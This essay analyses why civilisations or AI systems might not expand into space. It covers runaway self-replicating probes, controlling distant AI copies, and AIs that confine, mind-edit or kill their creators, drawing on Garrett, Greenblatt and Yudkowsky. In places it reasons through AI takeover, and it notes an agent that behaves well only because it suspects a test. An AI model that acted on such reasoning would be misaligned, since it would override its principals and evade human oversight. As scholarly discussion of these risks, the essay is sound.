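*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* cites Sagan and Newman for an estimate that runaway probes would consume the Galaxy within 150 generations and number about 10⁴⁷. The probes would reach that number if they slightly more than doubled in each generation. The number can't be right, because even if the probes used all the mass in the Galaxy, each would weigh only about a fiftieth of a gram. But heavier probes would run out of material some generations sooner, so the danger would be much the same.

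This case against expansion is simpler than the one based on disloyal agents, because a probe can get out of control without having wishes or plans of its own. The argument also doesn't depend on an AI being in charge, since a cautious human government could reach the same conclusion.

Ellery (2022) writes in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that neither Sagan nor Tipler clearly won their debate. Tipler had already conceded that mutation was a danger. By Wiley's account, he answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build machines in which any serious copying error prevents the copy from working at all. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) draws the same contrast between blind evolution and careful design.

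Wiley estimates the risk by comparing probes with cells. Exploring the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, or 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop cancer. Wiley concludes that a fleet of probes should have about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk, and less with good engineering.

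The comparison is shaky because it assumes that copying a probe is about as safe as copying a cell. No one has built such a probe, so its error rate is unknown. A body also has an immune system and neighbouring cells that can restrain a damaged cell, while a lone probe has nothing nearby to restrain it. The probes would also have to stay safe for millions of years. The calculation does show that 100 billion is not an impossibly large number of replications to get right.

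Wiley also suspects Sagan and Newman of imagining machines much stupider than an advanced civilisation would build. An intelligent probe could examine its offspring and recognise a dangerous one. Wiley argues that the cancer scenario is a worry for advanced probes only if someone can imagine it happening to a group of wise, brilliant humans exploring the Galaxy. But such humans might well declare independence. Intelligence makes a probe less likely to overlook a mutation but more able to rebel, so it would not reassure a ruler who fears rebellion.

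Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutant probes could prey on the others and slow or stop the exploration of a galaxy. Wiley replies that the original probes are already spreading outwards at full speed, so predators that are no faster could hardly catch them. This argument works well for probes at the frontier, but not for the home system, which predators could still reach because it isn't moving away from them.

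### Probes that wear out

Self-replicating probes might degrade until they can no longer copy themselves, rather than run wild. Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, proposed this as the reason that no alien probes have turned up in the Solar System. The idea comes from biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including the proteins that make up part of new ribosomes. If they make too many mistakes, each generation works worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a certain accuracy, however, the error rate stabilizes, and living cells normally operate in that range.

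A probe's tools could deteriorate in the same way. A slightly inaccurate cutter makes a worse cutter, which makes a worse one still, even if the computer's plans stay perfect. Error-correcting codes do not solve this, because the errors are in the hardware.

Kowald illustrates the effect with a deliberately simple model. After n generations, a probe works at a fraction S = qⁿ of its original quality, where q is the quality that each copy keeps. Building the next probe takes

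T = k / (S − S_d)

years. S_d is the quality at which replication stops, and k sets the overall pace. Kowald assumes that each copy loses 5 per cent of its quality (q = 0.95), that replication stops at 10 per cent, and that the first takes 500 years. Stars are 5 light-years apart, and probes travel at 1 per cent of light speed. The first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The probes never get beyond 225 light-years.

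The result depends heavily on the assumed loss. If each copy lost 0.01 per cent instead of 5, quality would take about 23,000 generations to fall to a tenth, and the same probes could travel about 115,000 light-years, more than the width of the Galaxy. The model also makes collapse inevitable by assuming that q is always below 1. Kowald agrees that a probe could avoid the problem, as cells do, but argues that checking every part takes time and extra machinery. In Kowald's view, engineers who live for at most a few thousand years want quick results from nearby stars, so they would choose a faster, less accurate probe that eventually fails.

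An AI that expects to exist for millions of years has much less reason to hurry. It could also prevent errors from accumulating by checking each new tool against a fixed physical standard, such as a wavelength of light, instead of against the tool that made it. Machinists can make surfaces flatter than any they started with by working three plates against one another in turn. Kowald's argument is therefore weak as a claim about what an AI could build. It is more useful as a design for probes that wear out before they get far, which a cautious ruler might want.

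### Limited probes and loyal ones

A ruler could set such a limit directly. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* describes Ellery's proposal to give self-replicating machines a "Hayflick limit", named after the limit on how many times ordinary human cells can divide. Each probe would carry a counter, and replication would stop when it ran out. If each generation travelled 20 light-years, a limit of 50 generations would keep every probe within 1,000 light-years of home.

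A counter limits distance much better than it limits numbers. Fifty rounds of doubling would produce about 10¹⁵ probes, so the machines would also need a rule against building in systems that other probes had already settled. A mutation could also disable the counter, just as most cancer cells bypass the natural limit on cell division. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers a code that shuts a probe down once its self-recognition program becomes too faulty. Damaged cells have a similar shutdown process, and cancer can result when it fails. The paper suggests that even a partly broken shutdown code might still make mutants die sooner.

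In response to Sagan and Newman, Ivliev proposes that probes replicate slowly, that others be able to audit the replication, and that the launching civilisation be able to terminate every site. That could work near home. Freitas's self-replicating probe would take 500 years to copy itself, so a civilisation up to 250 light-years away could learn of a fault and send an order before the copy was finished. It would still need an honest report and a shutdown system that carried out the order. For probes that copy themselves in a year, the limit falls to half a light-year, and no star other than the Sun is that close.

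Probes could also be made too simple to rebel. A machine that follows a fixed list of instructions to mine an asteroid and build a telescope has no goals that could drift, and nobody could persuade it to change sides. However, it could do little about a fault its designers did not foresee, and it would manage a colony of people poorly. Simple probes therefore help a civilization send out machines more than they help its members settle other systems.

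A superintelligence might also solve the loyalty problem outright, because it would only have to judge a mind it had designed itself, rather than every possible mind. Fast digital minds would help with testing. At a thousand times human speed, a trial colony at home could go through 10,000 years of experience in ten years. But the trial would miss any event that its designers had not thought to include, and a clever agent might behave well only because it suspected a test.

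An AI that bans expansion for a million years because it distrusts distant copies of itself has to keep its own goals stable for that long, through repairs, upgrades and everything it learns. Its goals could drift even if it never left home, and any safeguards that prevented this should work about as well in a distant copy. A colony does face additional risks, including isolation, unfamiliar conditions and capture by someone else. To justify trusting itself but none of its copies, the AI would have to believe that these risks make an enormous difference.

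### When a rebel colony would be dangerous

A rebellion is a reason to ban colonies only if it could do serious damage. Light from an attacking fleet's launch arrives before the fleet does. If the home system's telescopes see the launch from d light-years away, and the fleet travels at a fraction v of light speed, the warning is d/v − d years. A fleet travelling 20 light-years at 10 per cent of light speed would give 180 years of warning. At 99 per cent, the warning would be about ten weeks.

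During a long voyage, the defenders could also improve their technology. Wright and colleagues use this point to argue against the idea that machines sent out to destroy all life could clear the Galaxy. By the time the machines reached the far side, the colonies there would be millions of years more advanced, unless the machines had also improved along the way. A ruler that had frozen technology to keep its own society stable would lose this advantage.

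Some attacks might still succeed. A one-tonne object at 99 per cent of light speed has the energy of about 130,000 megatons of TNT. The strictest confinement, in which a ruler keeps a civilisation on a single planet, could make rebellion more dangerous. That civilisation would be far more vulnerable to such an impact than one spread over thousands of habitats, which might survive several.

Control fails over interstellar distances only if colonies are likely to drift despite every safeguard, the drift cannot be corrected in time, and it endangers the home system. A colony 20 light-years away could threaten the home system within decades, but the home system's ruler could also respond within that time. A colony 50,000 light-years away would be beyond timely correction, but the home system would have 450,000 years of warning if a fleet set out from there at 10 per cent of light speed. The colony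 could grow during that time, and so could the home system if its ruler let it. The case for a ban is strongest if colonies can change and arm themselves within a few years and no defence can stop a near-light-speed attack, because even a colony at the nearest star could then become a danger before the ruler could intervene.

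## Confinement for safety, peace or concealment

A ruling AI could keep its creators at home even if no colony could threaten it. It might think the voyage too dangerous for them, expect their descendants to fight one another, or want to hide from anyone else in space. The first two reasons apply to people and not to machines, so an AI that confined its creators for their own good might still send out probes.

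### Protecting people from the voyage

An AI's creators might tell it to put preventing harm to people above everything else. A familiar version of this rule is the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction of the 1940s, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. In his story *Little Lost Robot* (1947), engineers developing an interstellar drive sometimes have to work briefly in radiation that will do them no harm, but their robots keep rushing in to drag them out. To stop this, the engineers have robots built without the clause about doing nothing.

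A starship would set off the same reflex. Let r_v be the chance that a traveller dies on the voyage, and r_h the chance of dying at home over the same years. An absolute duty to prevent harm forbids the trip whenever r_v is larger, however small the difference and however much the traveller wants to go. An AI that weighed harm against other things would instead allow the trip when

B + A > (r_v − r_h) × L,

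where L is the loss if the traveller dies, B is what the traveller gains by going, and A is the weight the AI puts on letting people run their own lives. If r_v is 1 in 100 and r_h is 1 in 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.009L. Anyone who values the trip at more than 0.9 per cent of a life may then go, even if A is zero. With a large enough A, people may go for bad reasons or for none.

Autonomy is harder to weigh on a voyage lasting generations, because children born on the ship never chose to go. They might also have little freedom. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Gottlieb (2023) expects strict policing in early settlements, where conditions are harsh, though he doubts that life in space should be judged by the liberties people have on Earth. An AI that cared about autonomy might let adults leave in suspended animation but refuse to launch a ship whose passengers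 would raise families on the way.

The best reply to the protective argument is that staying on Earth is dangerous too. Milan Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid has about a 10⁻⁸ chance per year of wiping out humanity, or roughly 1 per cent over a million years. Gottlieb adds that a disaster can end a civilisation only if it reaches every separate group of people, and groups around different stars are hard to reach at once. A superintelligence could probably deflect asteroids, which somewhat weakens the argument from Ćirković's figure, but it could not keep Earth habitable indefinitely without enormous engineering.

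Whether this reply works depends on whom the AI is protecting. An AI that guards each living person will forbid a risky voyage even if the resulting colony would make the species safer, while one that guards the species might send people into space whether or not they want to go. Ćirković would object to both policies, because he regards freedoms as rights that no authority grants or may revoke. On that view, an AI shouldn't weigh A against L at all.

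### Preventing war among the colonies

In 2018 Torres, who writes on existential risk, argued in the journal *Futures* that space settlement could lead to war on an enormous scale, and gave a shorter version in the magazine *Nautilus*. The settlers' cultures would drift apart, and so would their bodies and brains, partly through natural selection but mostly because people would alter themselves. Eventually the settlers would struggle to understand one another, and some might doubt that the others were conscious.

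Strangers like these would have little reason to trust each other. When one side builds defences, its neighbour cannot tell them from preparations for an attack, so it arms itself too. This spiral, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, can end in war even if everyone wanted peace. On Earth, a government can interrupt the spiral by punishing whoever attacks. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called such a power the Leviathan. Rivals can also deter each other by threatening to retaliate.

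Torres expects both policing and deterrence to fail among the stars. Police sent from home could arrive decades late. Gottlieb cites Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can function if messages take up to about three months each way and an army can arrive within about six. Every other star is far outside that range. Deterrence requires the victim to know who attacked, which could be very hard with billions of species about. A civilisation that merely feared a future attack might also strike first.

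*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the argument in numbered premises and finds that they support a modest conclusion, that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war if people settle space. Torres's recommendation was much stronger, that "the longer the delay, the better". It depends on a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so an unlikely war counts as heavily as a likely one. Torres offered maximin in place of Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome. But maximin does not clearly favour staying on Earth, since the worst outcome there is also extinction.

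Torres's reasoning implies that a ruling AI could keep the peace only by stopping people from leaving, unless it could send a trustworthy guard with every ship.

The international relations scholar Daniel Deudney reached a similar conclusion about the Solar System in *Dark Skies* (2020). He would keep satellites, space science and asteroid defence, but give up colonies on Mars and the asteroids as well as large structures in space. One of his main fears is that whoever can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022), reviewing *Dark Skies*, agrees that if nobody governs the colonies, a deliberate strike is almost certainly more likely over the next few centuries than a natural impact big enough to destroy civilisation.

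Deudney also fears that space colonies could push a world government on Earth towards totalitarian rule. Without neighbours, such a government needs no army to resist them, but once there are colonies it becomes one government among several and faces threats from outside. Crawford answers that the colonies could join a federal world government from the start. Messages can already cross the Solar System in far less time than they took to cross the thirteen original American states in 1787. This is a good answer for Mars, but not for Proxima Centauri, which a message would take more than four years to reach.

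Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, writes that Deudney seems to regard settling other stars as infeasible on any timescale worth considering. His restrictions would still prevent it, because a civilisation without industry in space would find starships very hard to build. Fenwick's main complaint is that Deudney hardly discusses the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth. Deudney also gives AI little attention. A ruling AI could provide the coercion, but it would then be much the sort of unchecked world government that he wants to avoid.

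In reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that aggression and the urge to hold territory come from natural selection, so beings that no longer evolve that way should lose them. This argument leaves out the security dilemma, which can turn peaceful neighbours into enemies. Ćirković accepts that beings that are no longer biological could still have conflicting goals, but he wants proof that these would lead to war.

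Ćirković is more convincing on the practical difficulties. An invading fleet would be far from its supplies and would face defenders who could destroy whatever it had come to take, while billions of undefended stars offered the same resources. Torres had also raised the possibility of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, but Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release. These difficulties make conquest look pointless, but they matter less to an attacker who wants only to destroy, since a projectile close to light speed needs no supply line and its target may get only weeks of warning. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* argues more simply against Torres that colonies sharing no resources and seldom in contact have little to fight about.

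Ćirković's last objection, which matters most for confinement, is that people who can redesign themselves will grow apart on Earth too, within easy reach of each other's weapons. If diversity leads to war, keeping everyone on one planet makes the problem worse unless the authorities also stop people from becoming different. An AI that confined its creators for the sake of peace would therefore have to control how they changed as well as where they went. Ćirković calls this repugnant and blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity.

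### Preventing suffering

Settlement could also go badly without war. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik (2015) argues that settlement would probably increase total suffering, for example by spreading wild animals to new worlds. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, the Center points out that a settled future might contain vastly more minds than have ever lived, so even a partial failure could multiply suffering by a huge factor.

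Gottlieb offers a way to compare futures with and without settlement, using two numbers that he takes from Althaus. One is an empirical guess at how much good a future will contain for each unit of bad. The other is a moral judgement about how many units of good it takes to outweigh one unit of bad. If G and B are the expected amounts of good and bad, and n is the moral exchange rate, then the value of a future is

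V = G − nB = B × (G/B − n).

Suppose two AIs agree that the future will hold three units of good for each unit of bad. The first counts each unit of bad twice (n = 2), which gives V = B, so it thinks the future worth having. The second counts it five times (n = 5), which gives V = −2B. If settlement would make both the good and the bad a thousand times larger, V would rise to 1,000B for the first AI and fall to −2,000B for the second. The two could therefore disagree about whether anyone should leave Earth even if they agreed on every fact.

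Althaus suggests finding one's own n by imagining a new world in which x people live in a utopia while 100 others suffer extremely, and asking how large x must be before one would create it. For someone who believes that only suffering counts, no x is large enough. An AI with that view would oppose any settlement that added suffering. It would also have reason to want no one left alive on the home planet, which would be a greater danger to its creators than confinement.

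Gottlieb himself leans towards settlement, though without much confidence. He thinks people cause a lot of suffering as a by-product of getting what they want cheaply, as in factory farming, and that technology can often remove the by-product. Raising livestock in a space colony would be so impractical that settlers would have a strong reason to grow meat without animals. He also discusses a case from Kovic, in which 10 billion people live well on Earth, 2 billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and 500,000 on Mars are even sicker. Gottlieb argues that on most moral theories this is better than Earth alone, as long as the lives on Venus and Mars are worth living, though an AI with a high n would disagree.

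Even a strong concern about suffering need not lead to a ban. Tomasik advises against opposing other people's hopes of spacefaring, because so many care about them, and recommends working to improve a future in which space is settled. A ruling AI would be unusually well placed to do this, since if it could stop every ship, it could probably also stop only those carrying wild animals or the means to run cruel simulations. It might even want to send out its own machines because, as Ćirković notes, animals on any other worlds with life will go on suffering if humanity stays home.

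### Hiding from aliens

In Nautilus, Torres assumes that nobody else is out there. An AI that did not assume this might still keep its creators home, because colonies could attract attention. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) popularised the idea that each civilisation hides because any that reveals itself risks destruction. The danger would be greatest for a newcomer. *Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that a young AI that expands will meet others billions of years older and far stronger.

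Hiding would be difficult, however, because Earth's air has held oxygen for around two billion years, and a distant astronomer with a good enough telescope could take that as a sign of life. An AI that forbids colonies would therefore avoid creating new targets but keep everyone on a planet that aliens could already have identified as inhabited. Ćirković argues against Torres that if hostile aliens exist, a civilisation confined to Earth is easy to exterminate and has left the rest of the universe to them. Scattering would be the better defence against an enemy that could strike only a few places, but hiding would be better against one that would hunt down every colony it learned of.

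Concealment also gives an AI a reason to treat machines and people differently. Launching a 10-kilogram probe could take far less energy than launching a crewed ship, and the probe would not need a warm, lit habitat at its destination. An AI worried about detection might ban its creators' ships and send a few small machines of its own. This scenario requires no exotic physics, but there is no evidence of hostile aliens, or of any aliens at all.

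### Respecting a cosmic host

An AI might hold back from expansion out of deference, even to beings it had never met. Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) suggests that the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", which might be a set of advanced civilisations elsewhere, may amount to norms for everyone. Humanity could then have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that acts as a good cosmic citizen instead of insisting that human norms prevail.

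Following a host's norms would keep people at home only if those norms forbade settlement. A host could want newcomers to leave distant stars alone, want them to secure resources for common use, or not care. An AI that had no contact with the host would have to infer the norms by reasoning about what powerful strangers probably agreed on, and its answer might mostly reflect its own assumptions. This is a considerably more speculative reason for a ban than hiding from aliens, because it depends on a host existing, on the AI guessing its wishes correctly and on those wishes being restrictive.

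### Acting as if someone is watching

*Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* argues that an AI can never be certain it isn't living in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation might shut it down if the AI expands. A rational AI, the essay concludes, must therefore act as though somebody could always be watching, cooperate with weaker beings and stay put. An AI persuaded by this might also have to stop its creators from leaving, if the watchers would object to anyone's expansion.

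The essay supports its claim about uncertainty by pointing out that the speed of light limits how far an AI can look for an observer. This limit is relevant to an observer elsewhere in space, but not to a simulator outside the simulated universe. A better argument would be that a galaxy full of minds might take much more computing power to simulate than one busy planet, so a simulator might stop the program when the computing power required rose.

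Even then, the possibility of being watched doesn't by itself show whether the AI should expand. That depends on whether expansion makes a shutdown more likely than restraint does, and the AI has no evidence either way. Someone who built a simulation to study expanding civilisations might end it out of boredom if the AI didn't expand. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* criticises Torres for treating remote possibilities as grounds for drastic action, and that criticism applies more strongly here. The essay, written with help from ChatGPT, gives no probabilities, and the risk of shutdown is the most speculative of the reasons for restraint.

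### When nobody wants to leave

An AI might keep its creators home without forbidding them to leave. If it cured their diseases, gave them long lives and built them virtual worlds more interesting than any real planet, most might be happy where they were and see no reason to spend centuries travelling.

That could easily describe most people, but it would prevent the settlement of other stars only if it described nearly all of them for a very long time. If one person in ten million still wanted to go, a population of ten billion would contain a thousand volunteers. Their children might inherit the taste for travel, and their settlements would be the ones that grew. Contented people might also expand simply because it was easy. Ćirković cites Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), in which digital people live comfortably in virtual cities and send copies of themselves across space, though they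 have no need to escape anything.

One way to tell whether people are staying by choice is to see whether someone who changes their mind can board a ship and leave. If the AI refuses to let them go, there is a ban, though the AI may rarely have to enforce it. An AI could also control what people want, by editing their minds or by raising children who never learn that anyone once hoped to leave, so that nobody asks for a ship and the AI never has to refuse.

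Whether a contented civilisation would have lost anything is a separate question. Gottlieb imagines a future in which art, science and learning have disappeared and later generations do not know what they are missing. Nobody suffers, but he still counts it as an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ćirković takes a similar view of a humanity living safely in "a kind of zoo or preserve" among friendly aliens. A civilisation that stayed home but kept its art and science would have lost much less, though Crawford would still regret the discoveries it never made.

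### A delay or a ban

Nearly all of these motives could lead a benevolent AI either to delay expansion into space or to forbid it permanently. Deudney favors delay. Fenwick thought Deudney's book came close to concluding that leaving Earth could never be safe, but Deudney told Crawford that he had not meant a permanent ban. He has in mind "at least the next several centuries" and accepts that humanity must eventually leave to survive. Gottlieb's case for settlement also allows for waiting until people are wiser or have better ships.

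A delay of that length would add almost nothing to the millions of years needed to cross the Galaxy. Crawford worries that a civilisation might miss a brief chance to establish itself in space. This worry is weaker if a ruling AI can preserve the necessary knowledge and machinery through the pause, although the AI must also be willing to hand them over afterwards.

A restriction on space expansion is only a delay if the condition for lifting it can be met. An AI waiting for safer ships can tell its engineers how safe they must be, but if it demands zero risk, the wait will never end. An AI that restricts expansion to prevent war might relent once it could build guards it trusted. But if it objects to distance itself, as Torres does, the restriction will be permanent because the distances will not shrink.

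If the creators have paused expansion to deliberate and can end the pause themselves, the AI is only holding them to their own decision. But an AI that alone judges when they are ready can keep finding reasons to extend the wait. During a long pause, it might also make life at home so pleasant that the creators no longer want to leave by the time it offers them ships.

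## AI that displaces its creators and expands in their place

An AI that confined its creators for their own good would at least keep them alive. A less friendly one might end their expansion by killing them or pushing them aside, then spread from their world to other stars itself.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that superintelligence usually arrives and ends a civilisation before it is established on several planets. Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, argues that AI advances faster than space settlement because it depends on computing power and data, while settlers have to contend with energy, materials and their own biology. He thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away and a self-sustaining settlement on another planet many decades or even centuries away, and that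 until such a settlement exists, one disaster could reach everyone.

AI could destroy its creators in two ways. Rival groups might hand their weapons to AI systems that react too fast for anyone to stop a nuclear war, which could destroy the machines as well as the people. Or a superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and release an engineered virus. Garrett argues that people living on several planets could survive the loss of one, learn from it, and test new AIs in isolation. But a second planet would protect people better from the virus than from the superintelligence, which could reach Mars in minutes by radio or in months by rocket after killing everyone on Earth.

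### Garrett's estimate of how long civilisations last

Garrett connects the proposal to the failed search for alien signals through the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three terms are the shares of planets that develop life, intelligence and advanced technology. L is the number of years a civilisation transmits.

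Garrett estimates that the first three terms of the Drake equation multiply to about 0.1 and, optimistically, that the next three also multiply to 0.1, which gives N = 0.01L. If AI ends civilisations before they can spread to other planets, L might be 100 to 200 years, and N would be 1 or 2. Finding so few would be very hard, so the estimate is consistent with our having detected none.

However, the 100 to 200 years is an assumption, and other assumptions fit just as well. Garrett notes that biologists often suggest far smaller values for the three middle terms. If their product were one in a million, N would be only 0.1 even if each civilisation transmitted for a million years.

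### Why the machines should be visible

Garrett's figures also imply many superintelligences. Without L, the equation gives 0.01 new civilisations per year, or one per century. At that rate, the Galaxy would have produced 50 million civilisations in the past five billion years. If one in a million of their AIs had settled other stars, there would have been 50 separate waves of machines, any one of which had time to cross the Galaxy. Garrett accepts that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the Galaxy.

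The standard objection to using AI to explain why we see no alien civilisations is that an AI that kills its makers and spreads is itself the kind of lasting, expanding life that the Great Filter is supposed to prevent. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, took the objection from an aside by Robin Hanson, who wrote that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's ideas, similarly argues that a rogue AI that colonises the universe has passed the filter just as much as its makers would have.

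The objection doesn't show that AI is safe. Lewis points out that intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare and still have only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. Lewis finds it hard to believe that most of the filter lies ahead of humanity and that expanding AI is the main danger in it. *Superintelligence 27* goes further and concludes that AI is less worrying than people think. This inference is weak because an AI that served its creators well might also spread and be visible. The absence of visible expansion is evidence against both kinds of AI, so it does little to show which kind a civilisation is more likely to build.

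An expanding AI could go unseen. One reader of Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), a post on LessWrong, suggested that AIs spread at almost the speed of light and kill everyone they reach. An AI that set out from 1,000 light-years away at 99 per cent of light speed would arrive only about ten years after the light from its departure. Those who could have seen the AIs would be dead, which would explain why living observers see none. But the AIs would still be expanding on an enormous scale.

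The machines could also be hard to see because they are small. Ivliev expects successful expansion to leave weak traces, such as local probes and small-scale mining, rather than capture the starlight of whole galaxies. This fits a cautious AI better than one that killed its creators for their planet's matter. An AI that needs resources badly enough to kill for them is unlikely to leave almost all of the Galaxy's other resources untouched.

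### Killing without spreading

For AI to explain why nothing has spread through space, it must destroy its creators and then not expand itself. But whatever goal leads an AI to wipe out a civilisation, whether power, resources or safety, seems likely to lead it to expand once nobody is left to resist. An AI could also fail before it expands, but it would have to do so after becoming powerful enough to kill everyone and before launching a single self-replicating probe.

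The strength of this objection depends on why the AI kills people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt lists several possible reasons. One is industrial expansion, in which factories and power plants grow until people can no longer live among them. An AI that kills for this reason is already expanding and has no obvious stopping point. Another is that the AI wants to kill people, or to change them so completely that it amounts to killing them. It may have developed odd preferences about humans because they featured so heavily in its training. Greenblatt doubts that this is a large part of the danger but doesn't dismiss it. Such preferences could be satisfied entirely on Earth, so they would give the AI no reason to leave.

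### AIs that destroy themselves

Raiden suggested that many hostile AIs might be too unstable to last. An AI's goals might contradict one another, or change whenever it examined them. It might also break down on learning that its goals depended on a mistaken picture of the world. Most such systems would crash. But developers would keep repairing them, and before reaching a stable design they might produce an AI that could gain great power but not remain stable. It could then destroy itself and its makers. Raiden pointed out that humans, too, can reason their way to power while remaining seriously flawed.

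A reader replied that an AI like this might first build simple self-replicating probes, which would do no philosophical reasoning that could go wrong and would keep spreading after the AI broke down. Raiden gave three answers: most goals do not require simple probes, an AI would be able to build destructive weapons long before it could build probes, and a probe able to settle the Galaxy might need enough intelligence to fail in the same way. The third answer is the least convincing, since a machine can copy itself without being able to revise its goals. The second is better, because a factory that can rebuild itself from raw rock is probably much harder to make than a plague.

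Even so, self-destruction has to be extremely reliable. The reader imagined 100,000 such AIs in humanity's past. For an even chance that none left working probes behind, each must have had less than about a 7 in a million chance of doing so. The creators' failure has to be just as reliable. Another reader noted that people already fear AI, so some species might decide never to build it, and a single long-lived ruler of a planet could enforce that decision.

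If the AI died out, new intelligent species could evolve on Earth and try to expand into space. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson argues that a disaster which spares even simple life delays expansion rather than acting as a filter. Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years, and animals took about half a billion years to go from their first clear fossils to humans.

This reply works only if each attempt has a reasonable chance of surviving AI. Ten attempts with a one in ten chance each give the planet a 65 per cent chance of at least one survivor, but with a one in a million chance each, the overall chance is only one in 100,000. To keep a planet from eventually producing a survivor, a self-destructive AI would have to be either nearly impossible to survive or thorough enough to sterilise the planet.

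### Machines that stop when their makers die out

An AI might outlive its creators without having harmed them. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects humanity to die out because people choose to have too few children, and suspects that alien civilisations do the same. In Dougan's model, if fertility settles at about 1.35 children per woman, below the 2.1 needed to replace each generation, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to around 10 million by the first half of the 2500s, and reaches about 10,000 by 3000. At 0.6 children per woman, it falls to 10,000 by 2434.

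Machines would take over more of the work as the population shrank, which raises the question of why alien machines have not colonised the Galaxy. Dougan answers that machines never become conscious, and that they remain tools and stop working when the last of their makers dies.

Dougan argues that machines cannot become conscious partly because, if they could, someone would have seen them spreading. This makes the argument circular when it is used to explain the silence. It also assumes that a machine must be conscious to carry on alone. A self-replicating probe needs working instructions and raw materials, and it can keep copying itself even if no one is alive to want the result. If Ivliev is right that industry able to extend itself through space is 50 to 200 years away, people would have centuries to launch such a probe before their numbers fell to Dougan's extinction threshold.

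The population forecast has a similar weakness. Dougan notes that no advanced economy has reversed a falling fertility trend, but those trends are averages, and some groups still have large families. A community of 100,000 that grew by 2 per cent a year would reach ten billion in under 600 years. Extinction would require every such community on every inhabited planet to give up its way of life.

### Killing for security

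Fear gives an AI a better reason to kill its creators and then stop. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which could be a match for the first even though they may not be. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing them would probably be easier than protecting everything the AI owns from whatever they build next. An AI with modest needs might kill its creators for this reason and then want nothing more.

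But an AI that killed its makers to be safe would hardly ignore other inhabited planets, any of which might one day produce a rival. At the very least, it would want telescopes and probes to watch for rivals. It might also take territory pre-emptively so that no rival could have it. It would stay at home only if it feared its own distant agents more than it feared aliens.

An AI could also kill its creators and stay home. The ruler in the control argument refuses to create agents it cannot supervise, and it may also distrust its creators, since it did not design them. If it killed them instead of guarding them, nobody would leave, and only the machine would remain in the home system. This is the most coherent way to reconcile a deadly AI with an empty Galaxy, but it is open to the same objection as the control argument, that a superintelligence might be able to build loyal copies. It would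 also have to happen almost everywhere.

### Leaving the creators a planet

An AI could expand through the Galaxy without killing anyone. It might leave its creators one planet or one planetary system, where they could live well but never expand further, and take the rest of the Galaxy for itself.

The case for expecting this is that it would cost so little. A planet of radius r at distance d from its star blocks a fraction

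πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

of the star's light. For Earth the fraction is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of its income. Once it had other stars, the share would be smaller still.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues that having vast resources would not make an AI willing to give up even a small part of them. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77.18 of that fortune, and Arnault does not give $77.18 to anyone who asks.

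The two sides mostly agree about the price. Greenblatt also thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Let c be that fraction, V the value the AI places on everything it could do with all its resources, and h the value it places on sparing Earth. If each unit of resources is worth the same to it, it spares Earth when

h > cV.

With c at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, an AI would leave Earth its sunlight if it cared about Earth even one part in two billion as much as it cares about everything else. Yudkowsky's claim is about AIs that don't care about Earth at all, which have an h of zero and would give up nothing to spare it. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a critic accepts the claim for AIs of that kind. It is still disputed whether h would be exactly zero.

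A slight concern for its creators might lead an AI to leave them a small share of the resources, but wouldn't guarantee it. Most people would give up more than a billionth of what they have to protect weaker creatures, and an AI trained on human writing might pick up a little of the same concern. However, an AI with one weak preference may have thousands, and some of the others might favor using Earth for something else. It might also care about people in a way they would hate.

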